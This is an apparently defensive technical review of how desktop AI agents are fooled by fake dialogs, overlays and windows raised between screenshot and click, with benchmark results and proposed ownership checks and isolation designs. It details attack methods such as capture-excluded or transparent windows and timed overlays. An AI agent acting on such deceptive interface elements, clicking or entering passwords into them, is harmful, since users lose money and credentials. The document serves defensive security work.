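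The pop-up scores measure clicks, but a click on a fake "Authorize" button may do no harm by itself. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL agents on pop-ups in web pages, using 171 runs of a browser agent and one screenshot from each of 234 pages for a computer-use agent. It found that agents can often start to follow an attack but complete it much less often. Click rates can therefore overstate the damage, though they don't overstate how often agents fail to recognise a fake.

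In the same benchmark, defences stopped these obvious pop-ups more effectively than they stopped the benchmark's own attack pages. A defence that works well against pop-ups may therefore still miss a less obvious deception.

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that tracks where information comes from. It gives the user, the agent's decision-making component and the environment separate trust levels, and information takes the level of its source. These labels are too coarse to distinguish a real prompt from a fake, since both come from the environment. Each of the 332 test scenarios has a still image and an instruction, so there is no live window whose owner the agent could look up.

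Tests on newer models provide less evidence about fake dialogs. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* includes agents that run on GPT-5.5, and its Windows tests let an attacker insert instructions into dialogs and notifications. Claude Code, the most resistant agent, failed in more than a quarter of the platform's attacks. That figure covers many kinds of attack, including malicious requests from users, so it is not a rate for fake system dialogs. Xu tested Claude Opus 4.6 against a malicious desktop application, but studied changes to the screen between the screenshot and the click.

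*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) tested attacks on phone agents by malicious Android apps, including fake interface elements drawn over other apps. The attacks succeeded consistently in controlled trials. According to the paper, Android gives outside agents no trusted signal for telling a real system dialog from an overlay. The paper suggests that the system could cryptographically sign important interface elements or display critical dialogs in a protected environment. Desktop harnesses have an advantage on most systems because they can at least trace an ordinary window to a process.

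None of these results shows how much knowing a window's owner would help. Ding and colleagues supplied only screenshots, Li and colleagues used still images, and the browser would have owned all the web pop-ups. A useful experiment would open fake dialogs as real windows from a separate process and run the same agent with and without an ownership check. Pictures pasted onto a screenshot would not work, because the check would find the real window at that point. Some of the fakes should come from AppleScript or a dialog tool, so that the owner is a genuine program.

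The experiment should also include genuine prompts, because a defence that refuses too much can look effective. When Ding and colleagues combined MirrorGuard, a safety monitor for agents, with one of the open models, the combination had the lowest attack rate in their comparison but also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. An ownership check that blocked every password prompt would stop every fake, but it would also prevent the agent from doing legitimate work that needs a password.

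## Checking ownership at the moment of the click

An ownership check is accurate only at the moment the harness makes it. The click comes later, because the model needs time to read the screenshot and choose an action. If another window appears in the meantime, the harness may verify one program and then click on another. Programmers call this interval a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

The change does not have to be an attack. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the Forbes home page, where an advertisement can load after the agent has taken its screenshot and cover the place it meant to click. They tested ten open-source agents on 14 web tasks in which something changed while the model was planning, and every agent failed some of them. One task was to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked.

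An ownership check would not prevent that purchase, because the same browser window shows both prices. It can help when another program's window receives the click. Desktop agents are especially vulnerable to this because they usually click on coordinates, regardless of what is there at the time. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the seven agents that used coordinates failed all five tasks in which the page's layout changed, while the three that selected elements in the page's structure passed all five.

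### A window that appears after the screenshot

Xu measured the gap on ten OSWorld tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 operating an Ubuntu virtual machine. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps on phones, with averages of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for five Android agents.

Xu then tested what a malicious application could do in that time. In the most effective attack on Claude, the application had a window ready but hidden when the harness took its screenshot. The model saw an ordinary checkout page and chose the "Place Order" button. One second after the screenshot, the hidden window appeared over the button, with a label about confirming a $9,999 transfer. That window received the click in all 45 trials, and the model reported that it had clicked "Place Order".

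| What appeared | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden window raised over the button | 45 of 45 | 57.8% | 0% |
| Full-screen overlay | 30 of 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Warning dialog in the centre of the screen | 0 of 45 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Banner in the corner | 0 of 45 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Invisible layer inside the web page | 45 of 45 | 91.1% | 100% |

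Xu placed the raised window where Claude tended to click, and Qwen clicked 5 to 20 pixels below its edge. The low scores for GPT-4o and Qwen are therefore not evidence that they detected the window. An attacker who knew where a model usually clicks could move the window to match.

The results for overlays and dialogs are harder to interpret. Xu says the windows appeared one second after the screenshot, but also reports that Claude usually declined to click because the centred dialog was in the way. Claude could not have seen a dialog that appeared after its screenshot. A summary in the same paper lists the overlays as visible when the harness took the screenshot, so these trials may partly measure how the model reacts to a window it can see.

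All three models now have successors. A faster model would shorten the gap, but any agent that works from a still image has one.

### What Xu's defence caught

Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before each action and makes three comparisons with the earlier state. If any comparison shows a suspicious change, the harness cancels the action.

The patch comparison examines a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point. It calculates a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, and cancels the action if the score is below 0.92. Ordinary activity left the score at 0.97 or higher, while the raised window reduced it to about 0.54. This comparison caught the raised window in all 45 trials.

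The global comparison covers the rest of the screen and cancels the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably. It caught every corner banner and centred dialog, as well as 15 full-screen overlays that the patch comparison had missed.

The window-list comparison looks for new X11 windows with words such as "security", "alert" or "warning" in their titles. It missed the raised window every time because, according to Xu, the window was already on the list while hidden and so did not count as new. A malicious application can also evade the check by choosing a title without those words. A hit test at the click point would have found a window that did not belong to the browser, whether or not it was new.

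Xu also concludes that the global comparison could not have caught the raised window, because the change was confined to the patch that this comparison ignores. The paper's own coordinates contradict this. The click was at (140, 247), so the ignored patch ran from 60 to 220 across the screen. The attacker's window was 210 pixels wide and 80 high, and ran from 100 to 310. A strip of 90 by 80 pixels was therefore outside the patch:

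90 × 80 = 7,200 pixels

7,200 ÷ (1,920 × 1,080) ≈ 0.35% of the screen

This is above the 0.2% threshold, so the global comparison should have detected the window if at least about 58% of the strip changed noticeably, which is likely for a red window over a web page. The patch comparison may be less essential than Xu suggests, at least for a window this size.

The evidence on false alarms is limited. Xu ran 30 trials without an attacker and the defence cancelled nothing, but zero alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The desktop was also unusually quiet. On this screen, 0.2% is about 64 by 64 pixels, so a chat notification or a small animated advertisement could trigger the global comparison.

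None of the three comparisons reliably detected the invisible layer in the web page. The layer changed no pixels and opened no window, yet it sent the order form to the attacker. An ownership check would miss it too, because the browser owns everything involved.

Jiang and colleagues propose a monitor inside the browser that records changes to the page's structure and layout while the model is planning, and cancels the action if it finds any. One of the agents failed on all 14 tasks without the monitor and on none with it, even though the researchers ran each task ten times. Adding a warning about page changes to the model's instructions made no measurable difference. Neither paper tested the monitor against Xu's invisible layer. It also reacts to harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement.

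### How each system chooses the window

A hit test can return a different window from the one the model saw, even if nothing has moved, because visibility and clickability are separate properties. Microsoft (2012) makes this distinction for Windows, and it also applies on macOS and Linux.

| Kind of window | What the screenshot contains | Where a click goes |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through | The window | To whatever is underneath |
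| Almost completely transparent | In effect, only what is underneath | Normally to the transparent window |
| Excluded from capture | What is underneath, or a blank area | Normally to the excluded window |

On Windows, the usual function for finding the window at a given point is WindowFromPoint. Microsoft's *WindowFromPoint function (winuser.h)* specifies that the function never returns a hidden or disabled window. A disabled window accepts no input but can still be visible, so the function may return a different window from the one in the screenshot.

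A harness should call WindowFromPoint and, if it needs the outermost window, move up the window hierarchy from the result. Microsoft's *WindowFromPoint, ChildWindowFromPoint, RealChildWindowFromPoint, when will it all end?* (2010) recommends ChildWindowFromPointEx to programmers who only want the outermost window, but Bacci, a developer of the GTK interface toolkit, found that only WindowFromPoint skips transparent layered windows. (A layered window is one that Windows draws from an image that can include transparency.)

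According to Microsoft's *Transparent Windows in WPF*, Windows skips a layered window if the pixel under the mouse is completely transparent, but an almost transparent pixel still catches the click. A program can also set a flag that makes the whole layered window click-through, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in the developer forum thread *Get mouse event for widget with trasparent background*. A malicious application can therefore show a window that doesn't take clicks, or use an effectively invisible window to catch them.

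**macOS.** The window list describes each window's area only as a rectangle, but macOS has a hit-test function, windowNumberAtPoint:belowWindowWithWindowNumber:. In the 3D program Blender, *Fix T95608* uses it to find which of the program's windows is under the pointer. The function can also return the number of another application's window, and the harness can look up that number in the window list to get the PID.

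The function measures vertical position from the bottom of the screen, while the window list measures it from the top. On a display 982 units high, a click at (512, 742) in the window list's coordinates becomes (512, 240) in the function's. A harness that skips this conversion will check the wrong part of the screen.

A program can make its window click-through by setting the property described in Apple's *ignoresMouseEvents*. A transparent window can also receive clicks if its program requests them, according to release notes that a contributor named Ken quoted on an Apple mailing list. The builder should test both cases, since a mistake in either would attribute the click to the wrong process.

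On X11, the harness searches down from the root window to the innermost window at the click point. Transparency has no effect on clicks, so a completely transparent window still receives them. To let clicks pass through its window, a program can set an input shape, which limits the area that receives them.

A client can also grab the pointer, as menus often do, and then receive clicks made over other programs' windows. The hit test would still return the window under the pointer. The harness can detect an existing grab by briefly trying to grab the pointer, which fails if another client already has it.

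**Wayland.** Each window has an input region, much like the X11 input shape. Only the compositor can read the region, and an ordinary client cannot request a hit test. On Sway, the harness can compare the click point with the rectangles in the window tree, but these do not show input regions or overlays. A GNOME Shell extension can find the topmost element that accepts clicks. Without such help from the compositor, the harness cannot determine the owner.

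### Windows that screenshots leave out

A person at the monitor can see a window that is missing from the agent's screenshot. Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* describes two settings that a Windows program can apply to its own windows. One leaves the window blank in captures. The other, available since Windows 10 version 2004, removes it entirely. The capture then shows the desktop behind the window, as IOActive's *The DRM Flag That Isn't DRM* explains, so nothing in the image suggests that a window is missing.

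Suppose such a window covers the "Place Order" button. The screenshot shows the button, the model chooses it correctly, and the hidden window receives the click. Taking another screenshot before the click would not help, because the window would be missing from both images. The hit test should still find the window, which gives an ownership check a clear advantage over Xu's pixel comparisons.

The harness can also read the setting directly with Microsoft's *GetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)*, which works from any process. The call fails under some conditions, and a failure does not show that the window is capturable. Signal uses the setting to keep messages out of Windows's automatic screen history, and recording software uses it to hide its own controls, so its presence is not evidence of malice. The model can't see an excluded window, so if one covers the click point, the harness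 should refuse the click and ask the user to move or close the window.

### A procedure for each click

A harness can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Save the owners with the screenshot.** The harness records each visible window's identifier, position, stacking order and owner. It reads the list again after the capture and takes a new screenshot if anything relevant has changed.
2. **Hit-test the point.** When the model returns a click, the harness converts the coordinates and finds the window that would receive it. It also looks for windows in front of that one which cover the same point.
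3. **Resolve the owner.** The harness finds the process behind the window and, where the system allows, keeps a reference that PID reuse cannot affect.
4. **Verify the program.** It checks the path, package or signature. This can take longer than the other steps, so the harness can save the result for as long as it has the same reference to the same running program.
5. **Compare with the screenshot.** The window and process should be the ones recorded in step 1.
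6. **Move the pointer, repeat the hit test and decide.** If the result is unchanged and the program is acceptable for this action, the harness clicks immediately.

Both steps are needed because step 4 detects a fake that was already in the screenshot and step 5 detects a window that appeared during the gap.

The harness needs to check window ownership at both ends of a drag. Before typing, it has to check which window has the keyboard focus, and it should send long text in short pieces, checking again before each one. If the focus changes partway through a password, the harness should stop and tell the user that another program may have received part of it.

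The right response to a failed check depends on what the action could do:

| Result | Ordinary click | Password, permission or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner, and the program is approved for this action | Act | Act, if the task explains the request |
| Same owner, but the program is not approved for this action | Act, unless the window imitates a system dialog | Stop |
| Different owner from the one at screenshot time | Take a new screenshot and let the model choose again | Stop |
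| A window in front covers the point, but the click would pass through it | Take a new screenshot, then ask the user | Stop |
| Owner unknown | Try once more, then act only if the action is easy to undo | Leave it to the user |

An unknown owner is a normal result of the lookup, especially under Wayland. A harness that stopped every time this happened would be useless on many Linux desktops, but one that always continued would give attackers a reason to make the lookup fail. The harness can open a menu or scroll without knowing the owner, but it should not enter a stored password.

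This rule is easier to enforce if the model never has the password. The model can ask the harness to fill in a particular stored password, and the harness types it only after the check succeeds. A click that grants a permission or approves a payment is harder to recognise from its coordinates. The harness can require the model to state what each click is for, but it should treat that statement as fallible because the model may have been deceived.

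When the harness asks the user, it should show the program's verified path or publisher but not the window's title, which an attacker may have written. The message it returns to the model should also leave out any text from the suspicious window, and "The click target belongs to a different program" is enough.

The harness also has to limit retries. Qian and colleagues found that Android agents often noticed they were in the wrong app after a misdirected tap and went back to try again, which gave the malicious app another chance. Restricting the agents to certain apps made this worse, because they returned to the attacker's app by the most direct route. The harness can reasonably take one new screenshot after an unexpected change of owner, but if the owner changes again at the same point, it should end the task.

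### One fake prompt on four systems

Suppose process 4312, running from a file in the downloads folder, opened the grey password box that interrupted the spreadsheet update. The box appears in the screenshot and is still open when the agent is about to click the password field.

| Step | Windows | macOS | X11 | Wayland, on Sway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit test | WindowFromPoint returns the grey box | The hit-test function returns the box's window number | The search from the root window ends at the box | The box's rectangle in the window tree contains the point |
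| Owner | 4312, from GetWindowThreadProcessId | 4312, from the window list | 4312, from XResQueryClientIds | 4312, from the window tree |
| Program | Unsigned file in the downloads folder | Program with an ad hoc signature | File in the downloads folder | File in the downloads folder |
| Genuine source of an administrator prompt | The secure desktop, under default settings | SecurityAgent, signed by Apple | The desktop's authentication agent | The authentication agent the user installed |
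| Same owner as at screenshot time? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| If a genuine system program had owned the box | Leave it to the user | Type the password, if the task explains the request | Leave it to the user if untrusted programs share the server | Leave it to the user |

Step 4 stops the fake. A harness that checked only for a change of owner would approve it, because the owner is the same at both times on every system.

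The last row differs because a match means something different on each platform. Even after a match, another program may receive the password on Windows, another client may record it on X11, and the executable may not be the one that opened the window on Sway. On an up-to-date system with System Integrity Protection on, the macOS check is the strongest of the four.

On GNOME, an ordinary harness would get no PID for the box and would leave it to the user. GNOME's own prompt is not a client window, so a harness with a suitable shell extension could stop as soon as it found that the box is one.

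If the attacker instead waited for a genuine SecurityAgent prompt and raised the grey box over it during the gap, the hit test would return a new window with a different owner, so steps 4 and 5 would both fail.

### False alarms when fakes are rare

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if nearly every window is genuine. In an invented example, an agent makes 100,000 clicks, of which 1,000 respond to password requests. Ten of those requests are fake. The check detects 95% of fakes and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine windows.

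| Invented example | Alarm on any click | Alarm only on password requests |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks checked | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Fakes | 10 | 10 |
| Fakes detected, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms, on average | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 0.9% | About 49% |

If the harness interrupted the user for every alarm, the user would see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one and would probably start approving them without looking. If it interrupted the user only for alarms about password requests, about half would be real.

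The harness should still check ordinary clicks, since Xu's raised window covered an ordinary web button. But it can respond to most mismatches on these clicks by taking a new screenshot, which adds one model turn and doesn't require the user's attention. At Xu's mean gap of 6.51 seconds, 1,000 extra turns would add about 1.8 hours to the 181 hours that the 100,000 clicks would take.

The false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate in this example. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would catch an average of 0.5 more fakes, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would prevent about 900 false alarms. A builder therefore needs thousands of ordinary clicks on realistic desktops, rather than 30, to measure the false alarm rate.

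### The time that remains

Xu's three comparisons took less than 0.1 seconds in total. If an ownership check takes 0.1 seconds and the click follows at once, the unguarded interval falls from 6.51 seconds to about 0.1 seconds. Repeating the hit test as the last step can shorten it further. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds for their browser monitor and about 10 seconds for planning.

Checking ownership at the moment of the click almost solves the problem for accidental changes. If a harmless window is equally likely to appear at any moment in the gap, the check would miss only about 1 in 65 such windows, because they would appear after it.

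An attacker may be able to time an attack better than chance. Jiang and colleagues argue that a web page cannot predict when the model will finish planning, which makes the remaining interval hard to time an attack for. But a malicious application on the same desktop may be able to see the pointer arrive at the button, and according to Xu, a new window takes only tens of milliseconds to appear. The harness should therefore move the pointer before the final hit test, so that if the application reacts to the movement, the test may find its window.

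To close the interval completely, the system would have to check the owner and deliver the click in a single operation. Jiang and colleagues propose this for browsers. The agent would submit an action with a condition, and the browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held. A Wayland compositor could do the same for windows, since it can identify each window's client and also delivers the input.

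X11 already has something close, because a client can grab the server, which then stops processing other clients' requests until the grab ends. A harness could grab the server, repeat the hit test, send the click and release the grab within a few milliseconds. This would keep ordinary programs from raising a window between the test and the click. It would not stop a determined attacker, because the X11 testing extension lets a client exempt itself from grabs.

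On Windows and macOS, the hit test and the click are separate calls, and another program can act between them. The harness can check the window's owner again right after the click. If the owner has changed unexpectedly, the harness can cancel any planned typing and warn the user. This check comes too late to undo a payment, but it can still prevent a password from being typed into the wrong window.

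## Showing the agent only windows from approved applications

A harness can avoid many decisions about individual dialogs by letting the agent see and operate only the applications the user has approved. If the spreadsheet program is the only approved application, the model should never see the grey password box, because the box belongs to another program.

The harness can hide unapproved windows on the desktop, or leave them there and omit them from screenshots, which ScreenCaptureKit allows on macOS. If it only omits them, it also needs to run the ownership check just before each click, because an omitted window can still receive the click.

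### Per-application approval in Claude

Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes this design for Claude on macOS and Windows. The first time Claude needs an application, the user sees a prompt with the choices "Allow for this session" and "Deny". An approval lasts until the session ends, or for 30 minutes if the session came from Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone.

The prompt also shows how much control Claude will have. This depends on the kind of application, and the user can't change it:

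| Level | What Claude can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Look at the application's windows in screenshots | Web browsers and trading software |
| Click only | Use the mouse to click and scroll, with no keyboard input | Terminals and programming environments |
| Full control | Use both mouse and keyboard without these limits | Everything else |

The limits partly steer Claude towards more precise tools. It can work on web pages through a browser extension and run commands through a separate tool, so view-only access to a browser does not keep it off the web. Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent about investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for Claude's mode for longer tasks, lists them as blocked by default.

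The click-only level gives some protection against ClickFix, because an agent that believes the malicious instructions still can't type the command into a terminal window. But a click can still do harm, for example by running a script in a programming environment.

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes the command-line version for macOS. The version's approval prompt warns that approving a terminal is equivalent to granting shell access, that Finder can read or write any file, and that System Settings can change system settings. The prompt also shows how many other applications Claude will hide while it works. Claude restores them when it finishes.

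The terminal that runs Claude stays visible to the user, but Claude's screenshots leave it out, so Claude can't read the approval prompts that appear there on the screen. Another program that can control the desktop could still answer them. The user can press Esc at any time to stop Claude, and the harness intercepts that key press so that malicious instructions can't use it to dismiss a dialog.

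On macOS 15 or later, Claude by default works in background windows and leaves the mouse pointer and keyboard to the user. It asks for permission the first time a task in each session needs the full screen. Anthropic does not say whether Claude still hides other windows in this mode, or how Claude delivers clicks. The method matters because a malicious window raised over a button can intercept a click sent to a point on the screen, but not one sent directly to the button's window.

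Users can also list applications that Claude may not use. Anthropic's help page warns that Claude may still affect a denied application through an allowed one. For example, if Claude clicks a link in a mail program, the link may open in Chrome, which the user has not approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

Finder creates a similar risk. An agent with permission to use Finder might open a downloaded program that it has no permission to operate, and the program would still run. Approval limits which windows Claude can see and use, but there is no sandbox between Claude and the applications.

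### Computer use in Codex

OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, the company's coding agent, on macOS. Codex can see and act only in the applications the user allows. If the user chooses "Always allow", the permission applies to later tasks until the user removes the application from a list in the settings.

Codex can operate a browser, including pages where the user is already signed in. It can't automate terminal applications or Codex itself, because that could let it bypass its security policies. It also can't authenticate as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts, so the user has to do both.

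OpenAI does not explain how Codex recognises such a prompt. Checking which program owns the window would miss an imitation inside an approved browser. Checking the prompt's appearance could catch that imitation but might miss a genuine prompt after Apple changed the design.

Codex can also work while the Mac is locked, if the user turns this on. It installs a plug-in that takes part in unlocking macOS. During a task, Codex unlocks the Mac and covers every display. If it detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or mouse, it locks the Mac again. A genuine password prompt that appears during such a task therefore has to wait until the user comes back and unlocks the Mac.

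### How the products identify an application

Neither company's documentation explains whether the product identifies an application by its name, bundle identifier, file path or code signature.

If a harness compared only names and bundle identifiers, a malicious program that copied the spreadsheet program's would share its approval, and the malicious program's password box would appear in the screenshot. A company considering either product could test for this with a harmless program that has an approved application's name and bundle identifier but a different signature.

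Anthropic also does not explain how Claude assigns applications to its three levels, so it is unclear whether a new or little-known browser would get the full control given to "everything else."

### What happens to a fake prompt and a genuine one

Suppose the user has approved only the spreadsheet program, and process 4312 opens the grey password box. If the harness attributes the box to the right process, the model doesn't see it and can't type into it, however convincing it looks. Anthropic describes hiding other applications when Claude starts to control the screen, but the box might open later. The Chrome example suggests that Claude's harness can also hide new windows from the model.

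The filter would also hide a dialog from osascript, Apple's script-running tool, unless the user had approved that tool. If a script got Finder to display the dialog and the user had approved Finder, the agent would still see it. The agent would also see a fake prompt in an email, because the approved mail program draws it.

Per-application approval can still limit what a deceived agent does. Suppose an email imitates a system message and tells Claude to open System Settings and let "System Helper" control the Mac. Claude would first have to ask for access to System Settings, and the user would see the warning about changing system settings. The user might then notice the deception, but might also trust Claude's explanation and approve the request.

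A genuine prompt is harder to handle. If the spreadsheet update needs an administrator's password, macOS displays a prompt that belongs to SecurityAgent, not to the spreadsheet program, so a strict filter would remove it along with the fakes. The model would see the update stop for no apparent reason, and might wait, restart it or look for another way to install it. Anthropic does not document what Claude does in this case.

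The harness can avoid this because it can still read the complete window list. When SecurityAgent opens a window, the harness can pause the agent and tell the user that macOS is waiting for an answer. It should check SecurityAgent's signature first, because notifying the user about a fake prompt would make them more likely to trust the prompt. The model only needs to know that the task is waiting for the user.

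Adding SecurityAgent to the approved applications would let the agent continue without the user. But the agent would then see every SecurityAgent prompt, including any that a malicious application triggered, and the harness would again have to judge each one.

Filtering can also hide ordinary windows that a task needs. Many desktop applications open a browser so the user can sign in, and an agent that can't see the browser can't tell what the application is waiting for.

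### A separate account and desktop on Windows

Microsoft gives the agent its own desktop. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced the agent workspace, in which an agent has a separate standard user account and a limited view of the user's desktop. The user can watch the agent and take over. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) adds that the preview version runs in a separate Windows session, so the agent and the user can work at the same time.

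The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in desktop and web applications. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced the agent's gradual release to Windows testers outside the European Economic Area. The workspace is off by default, and when an administrator turns it on, it is on for everyone who uses the computer.

By default, an agent in the workspace can use any application installed for all users, without a prompt for each one. The computer's owner can limit this by installing applications only for particular accounts. Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to be signed by a trusted source, but this requirement does not cover the programs whose windows the agents see. Microsoft does not describe any check on window ownership inside the workspace.

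If process 4312 runs in the user's session, its grey box opens on the user's desktop, not the agent's. The fake window could still reach the agent if the malicious program ran inside the workspace. The agent can be given access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads, and a malicious program in the user's account could leave a file there for the agent to open. Since a preview build in December 2025, Windows by default asks the user before sharing these folders. Separating the desktops does not block fakes inside web pages and emails.

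The user handles any genuine elevation prompt in their own session. If a program inside the workspace needs administrator rights, the result is less clear, because Microsoft does not describe how an elevation prompt would appear there. The task probably has to wait for the user, since the agent's account is a standard one and Microsoft states that an agent must not have more rights than the user who started it.

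Microsoft commits more firmly to this separation than to Administrator Protection. It says it built the workspace on recognised security boundaries and will apply its usual policy for security fixes to them. But the agent does not share the user's full profile, so it may lack some of the user's applications, saved logins and settings. The preview also has practical faults, such as preventing the computer from sleeping during an active Copilot conversation.

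Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, a broader set of tools for developers. One option restricts the files and network addresses that a process can reach, but leaves the process in the user's environment. Another gives the agent a separate session, with its own desktop, clipboard and input devices. Microsoft lists interface spoofing among the threats that separate sessions reduce.

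Microsoft planned for its execution containers to support only non-interactive sessions at first, which are of little use to an agent that works through visible windows. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) announces that the containers became generally available in October 2026, but it focuses on file and network access. A builder should confirm that the current version supports an interactive desktop before designing a desktop agent around it.

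### Virtual machines and cloud PCs

A virtual machine separates the agent's operating system from the user's, so a malicious application on the user's computer can't open a window on the virtual machine's display. It can still cover the viewer window in which the user watches the agent, so the harness should take screenshots from the virtual display rather than from the viewer.

The machine can also be remote. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* describes cloud PCs that agents can use on demand. Microsoft says that if an attacker takes over one of them, the damage should stay within that disposable machine. The company also plans small virtual machines that would use fewer resources than full ones, for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code.

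If the harness runs outside the virtual machine, the agent still sees genuine prompts and can answer them through the harness, even a Windows elevation prompt. This makes the agent less likely to get stuck, but it also means the agent can approve a malicious program's request. Web pages and any program the agent installs inside the machine can still show fake prompts.

A builder can reduce the harm from those fakes by giving the virtual machine an administrator password that works nowhere else. An attacker who captures it then controls only the virtual machine. This protection weakens as the user adds email accounts, company logins and private files to the virtual machine, which many useful tasks require. Someone also has to install and update a second set of applications, and the agent can't operate programs on the user's own desktop.

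### Coloured borders in Qubes OS

Qubes OS divides a user's work among several virtual machines but shows their windows together on one desktop. Each virtual machine sends its windows' contents to dom0, the trusted domain that controls the desktop. Dom0 draws a border around each window in the colour the user chose for that virtual machine. Programs in the virtual machine can draw anything inside the border, but they can't change the border itself.

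Suppose the user has a red virtual machine for general browsing and a green one for banking. If a hostile program in the red machine copies the bank's login window, the copy has a red border. The program could draw a green border inside its own window, but the red one would still surround it.

A border identifies the virtual machine, not the program. If the bank's real application and the hostile program ran in the same machine, their windows would have the same color border.

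By default, a program in an ordinary Qubes virtual machine can get administrator rights there without a password. A window in such a machine that asks for the administrator's password is therefore suspicious, whatever its colour.

An agent that runs inside one virtual machine can't see the borders, because dom0 adds them outside it. A harness in dom0 could see them, but it would also control the whole computer. Qubes keeps dom0 off the network to protect it, so a harness there couldn't send screenshots to an online model. The borders are mainly useful to a person who supervises the agent. Even a harness that could see them should read the window's recorded origin instead of relying on the borders, since a model might misjudge one border inside another.

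Qubes also requires users to replace their operating system, decide which virtual machine each task belongs in, and have enough memory to run several virtual machines at once. Programs that need a powerful graphics card often run poorly.

### Coloured borders with Waypipe

Waypipe displays Wayland programs from another computer on the local desktop, much as SSH can for X11 programs. Normally the local compositor receives only a connection from Waypipe. Waypipe's *Add support for the Wayland security context protocol* describes an option that attaches a security context, the label a sandbox gives a connection. The compositor can then restrict the remote programs or draw a coloured border around their windows.

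A fake password prompt from the remote computer would have the border, unlike the local desktop's own prompt. The local compositor draws the border, so an agent on the local desktop could see it in a capture of the whole screen, though a capture of a single window might leave it out.

The user has to turn the option on and can choose any application ID, so the label shows which connection a window came through, not which remote program drew it. The border appears only if the compositor supports security contexts and has a rule that draws it. A malicious program that runs locally, outside Waypipe, does not get the border.

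### Costs and test results

| Design | Fake prompt from another program | Genuine system prompt | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each application (Claude, Codex) | The agent doesn't see it, if the harness identifies the program correctly | The agent may not see it, or must leave it to the user | Approval prompts, and missing windows that a task needs |
| Windows agent workspace | It stays on the user's desktop | It stays with the user, if it appears in the user's session | Preview software, and a separate account without the user's full profile |
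| Virtual machine or cloud PC | It can't reach the agent's display from the user's computer | The agent can see and answer prompts inside the machine | A second system to run, update and sign in to |
| Qubes OS | Its border has the colour of its virtual machine | Its border also shows where it came from | A new operating system and more memory |
| Waypipe with a security context | A remote fake has a border, if the compositor draws one | A local prompt has no such border | Setup for each connection, and a compositor with a suitable rule |

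Neither the companies' documents nor the description of Waypipe's change reports a test with fake system dialogs. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how agents respond to the borders in Qubes.

The closest evidence comes from phones. In tests by Qian and colleagues, restricting Android agents to certain apps made one attack worse. Those agents could still end up in the wrong app after a misdirected tap, whereas a desktop harness can refuse the click.

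A useful desktop test would run the same tasks under several of these designs, with fake and genuine prompts. It would count how often the agent entered a password into a fake prompt, how often it got stuck on a genuine one, and how often it had to interrupt the user.
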